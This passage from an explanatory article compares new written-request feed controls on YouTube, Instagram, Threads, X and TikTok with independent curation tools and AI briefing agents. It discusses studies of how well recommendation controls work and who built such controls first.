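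The released version does less than the experiment's description suggested. According to YouTube's help page, the custom feed is a separate list opened from a button at the top of the Home screen. It works only in English, and each person can have one at a time. The page suggests asking for help to unwind after work "with guided meditations under 10 minutes". Someone who types "no Trump news" may well get a list without any, but the standard Home feed is still one tap away and can keep offering those videos.

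YouTube adds videos watched in the custom feed to the ordinary watch history, which may influence recommendations in the standard Home feed. Someone who uses the custom feed for meditation videos may therefore see more of them on the Home page. YouTube mentions no other way for a request to affect the standard feed.

YouTube still gives users more control than Instagram in one respect, because the user's description determines what the custom feed is about. YouTube doesn't explain how it orders the matching videos, and it could easily use the description only as a filter and rank the results by expected watch time. That may do little harm for meditations, but a request like "news about the election" matches thousands of videos, so their order would largely determine what the feed is like.

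X has promised more than this. In 2025 Elon Musk said that by December at the latest, users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's language model. Tubefilter noted in late November that this hadn't happened yet. X may have added the feature since, but the ranking code it published in August 2026 still adds up the predicted probabilities of replies, likes and other actions. TikTok introduced sliders in 2025 for a short list of broad subjects, such as sport and travel. The company said the sliders could make a subject more or less common but wouldn't remove it entirely.

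### Whether the controls work

Platforms have offered weaker controls for years. The best-known outside test of them is Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, in which almost 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Mozilla randomly assigned whether a volunteer's button pressed one of YouTube's own controls or, for a comparison group, did nothing. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

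*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, a later study by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, came to a much more favourable conclusion about the same button. It used automated accounts that watched many videos on one subject and then tried to remove that subject from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of such videos from the home page on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video that was already playing. The automated accounts were more persistent than most people would be, whereas Mozilla studied real people, whose histories were more varied and who may have pressed the button only now and then. In a survey for the later study, 44% of YouTube users hadn't known that the button existed.

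These results are too old to show whether the new controls work, but they show what a test has to cover. A control can remove unwanted recommendations from one screen but not another, and it can work for a bot that uses it persistently without helping the average user. The new controls should be easier to audit, because an auditor can check the feed against a written request. Suppose two accounts have the same history and one asks for guided meditations under ten minutes. An auditor can count how many of the videos are longer than that, or aren't meditations, without surveying users. An auditor could use a similar pair of accounts on Threads to measure how much "less politics" reduces political posts on each of the three days, and how quickly they return on the fourth.

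Neither Meta's announcement of Dear Algo nor YouTube's help page includes data on how well the products follow requests. The study of Dear Algo by Wang and colleagues measured app use instead. YouTube says it is closely monitoring the custom feed's effect on "views, watch time, and revenue". It has to, because creators' income depends on them. But a custom feed that helped people find one good video and then leave would look like a failure by all three measures.

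### Readers and assistants outside the platforms

A few independent services take written requests. The developers of one trained an open language model on the way people link to websites and used it to build a searchable index of about 40 million sites. A user can type something like "the intersection of painting and programming" and get pages by individuals who write about it, and the service also learns from the links that person opens. This is almost exactly the startup lsusr described, and it handles the discovery problem better than a reader that only filters subscriptions. Its developers have given no usage figures, so it is unclear whether anyone beyond a circle of enthusiasts uses it. Scour and the personal blog readers described earlier are also the work of individuals or very small teams.

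Other products are making it easier to collect material but don't yet use written goals to select from it. *Notable links* (2026) describes how WordPress.com extended its reader to combine blogs, Mastodon and Bluesky. Flipboard's Surf similarly combines feeds from Bluesky, Mastodon, Threads and RSS, and Gaffney expects Graze to supply the tools for building those feeds. A curation agent could get its posts from WordPress.com's reader or Surf, which would save its developer a lot of work.

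In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, which researches overnight and gives a ChatGPT user a short set of briefings each morning, based on past conversations and the user's requests. At first, only people paying $200 a month could use it. Pulse ends after a handful of items, so it has no endless scroll to keep people using it. People who run OpenClaw on their own computers can set up much the same thing with any sources they like. Some of lsusr's readers were apparently doing so, but outsiders can't tell how many people do.

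*Notable links* quotes a presentation, "After the Feed", which predicts that a chat with an assistant or a briefing from a personal agent will become the main way people reach information. Lazar and colleagues thought agents could displace feeds this way without any curation startup. *Notable links* agrees with the prediction and raises the concern that AI companies will be the next gatekeepers. Morning briefings compete most directly with news sites and newsletters. They are a weaker substitute for Instagram, where people also go to see their friends and pass the time.

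### Who moved first

The dates don't fit lsusr's story well. Graze came before the large platforms' tools, but it was a two-person company on a small network when Instagram and YouTube began their tests in late 2025, so it is unlikely to have worried either of them. Attie came after Your Algorithm and Dear Algo. Meta and YouTube acted before any startup had taken a noticeable share of their users' time.

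lsusr's point about the conflict of interest survives in a different form. It didn't stop the platforms from acting, but it may explain what they built. Every one of their new controls leaves engagement ranking in place for people who do nothing, and in the default feed it also stays in place, with adjustments, for people who do something. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* makes a similar argument, that few people will bother with manual controls and so the risk to Meta is small. A platform can offer such a feature to everyone at little cost to its revenue, and it needs no successful rival to make that worthwhile. YouTube still calls its custom feed experimental and warns that availability may change.

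The platforms have a large advantage in scale. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion users a day, so if one in 280 of them used one of its controls once, the company would match Graze's total for two years. The platforms' controls are in apps that people already open and where their friends already post, whereas Attie's users have to join a waiting list for a second app. A weak control on Instagram could therefore change more people's feeds than a much better one on Bluesky. But the small products change each feed much more. A Graze feed is a list chosen by its builder's rules, while someone who adds "gardening" on Instagram gets the old feed, probably with more gardening in it.
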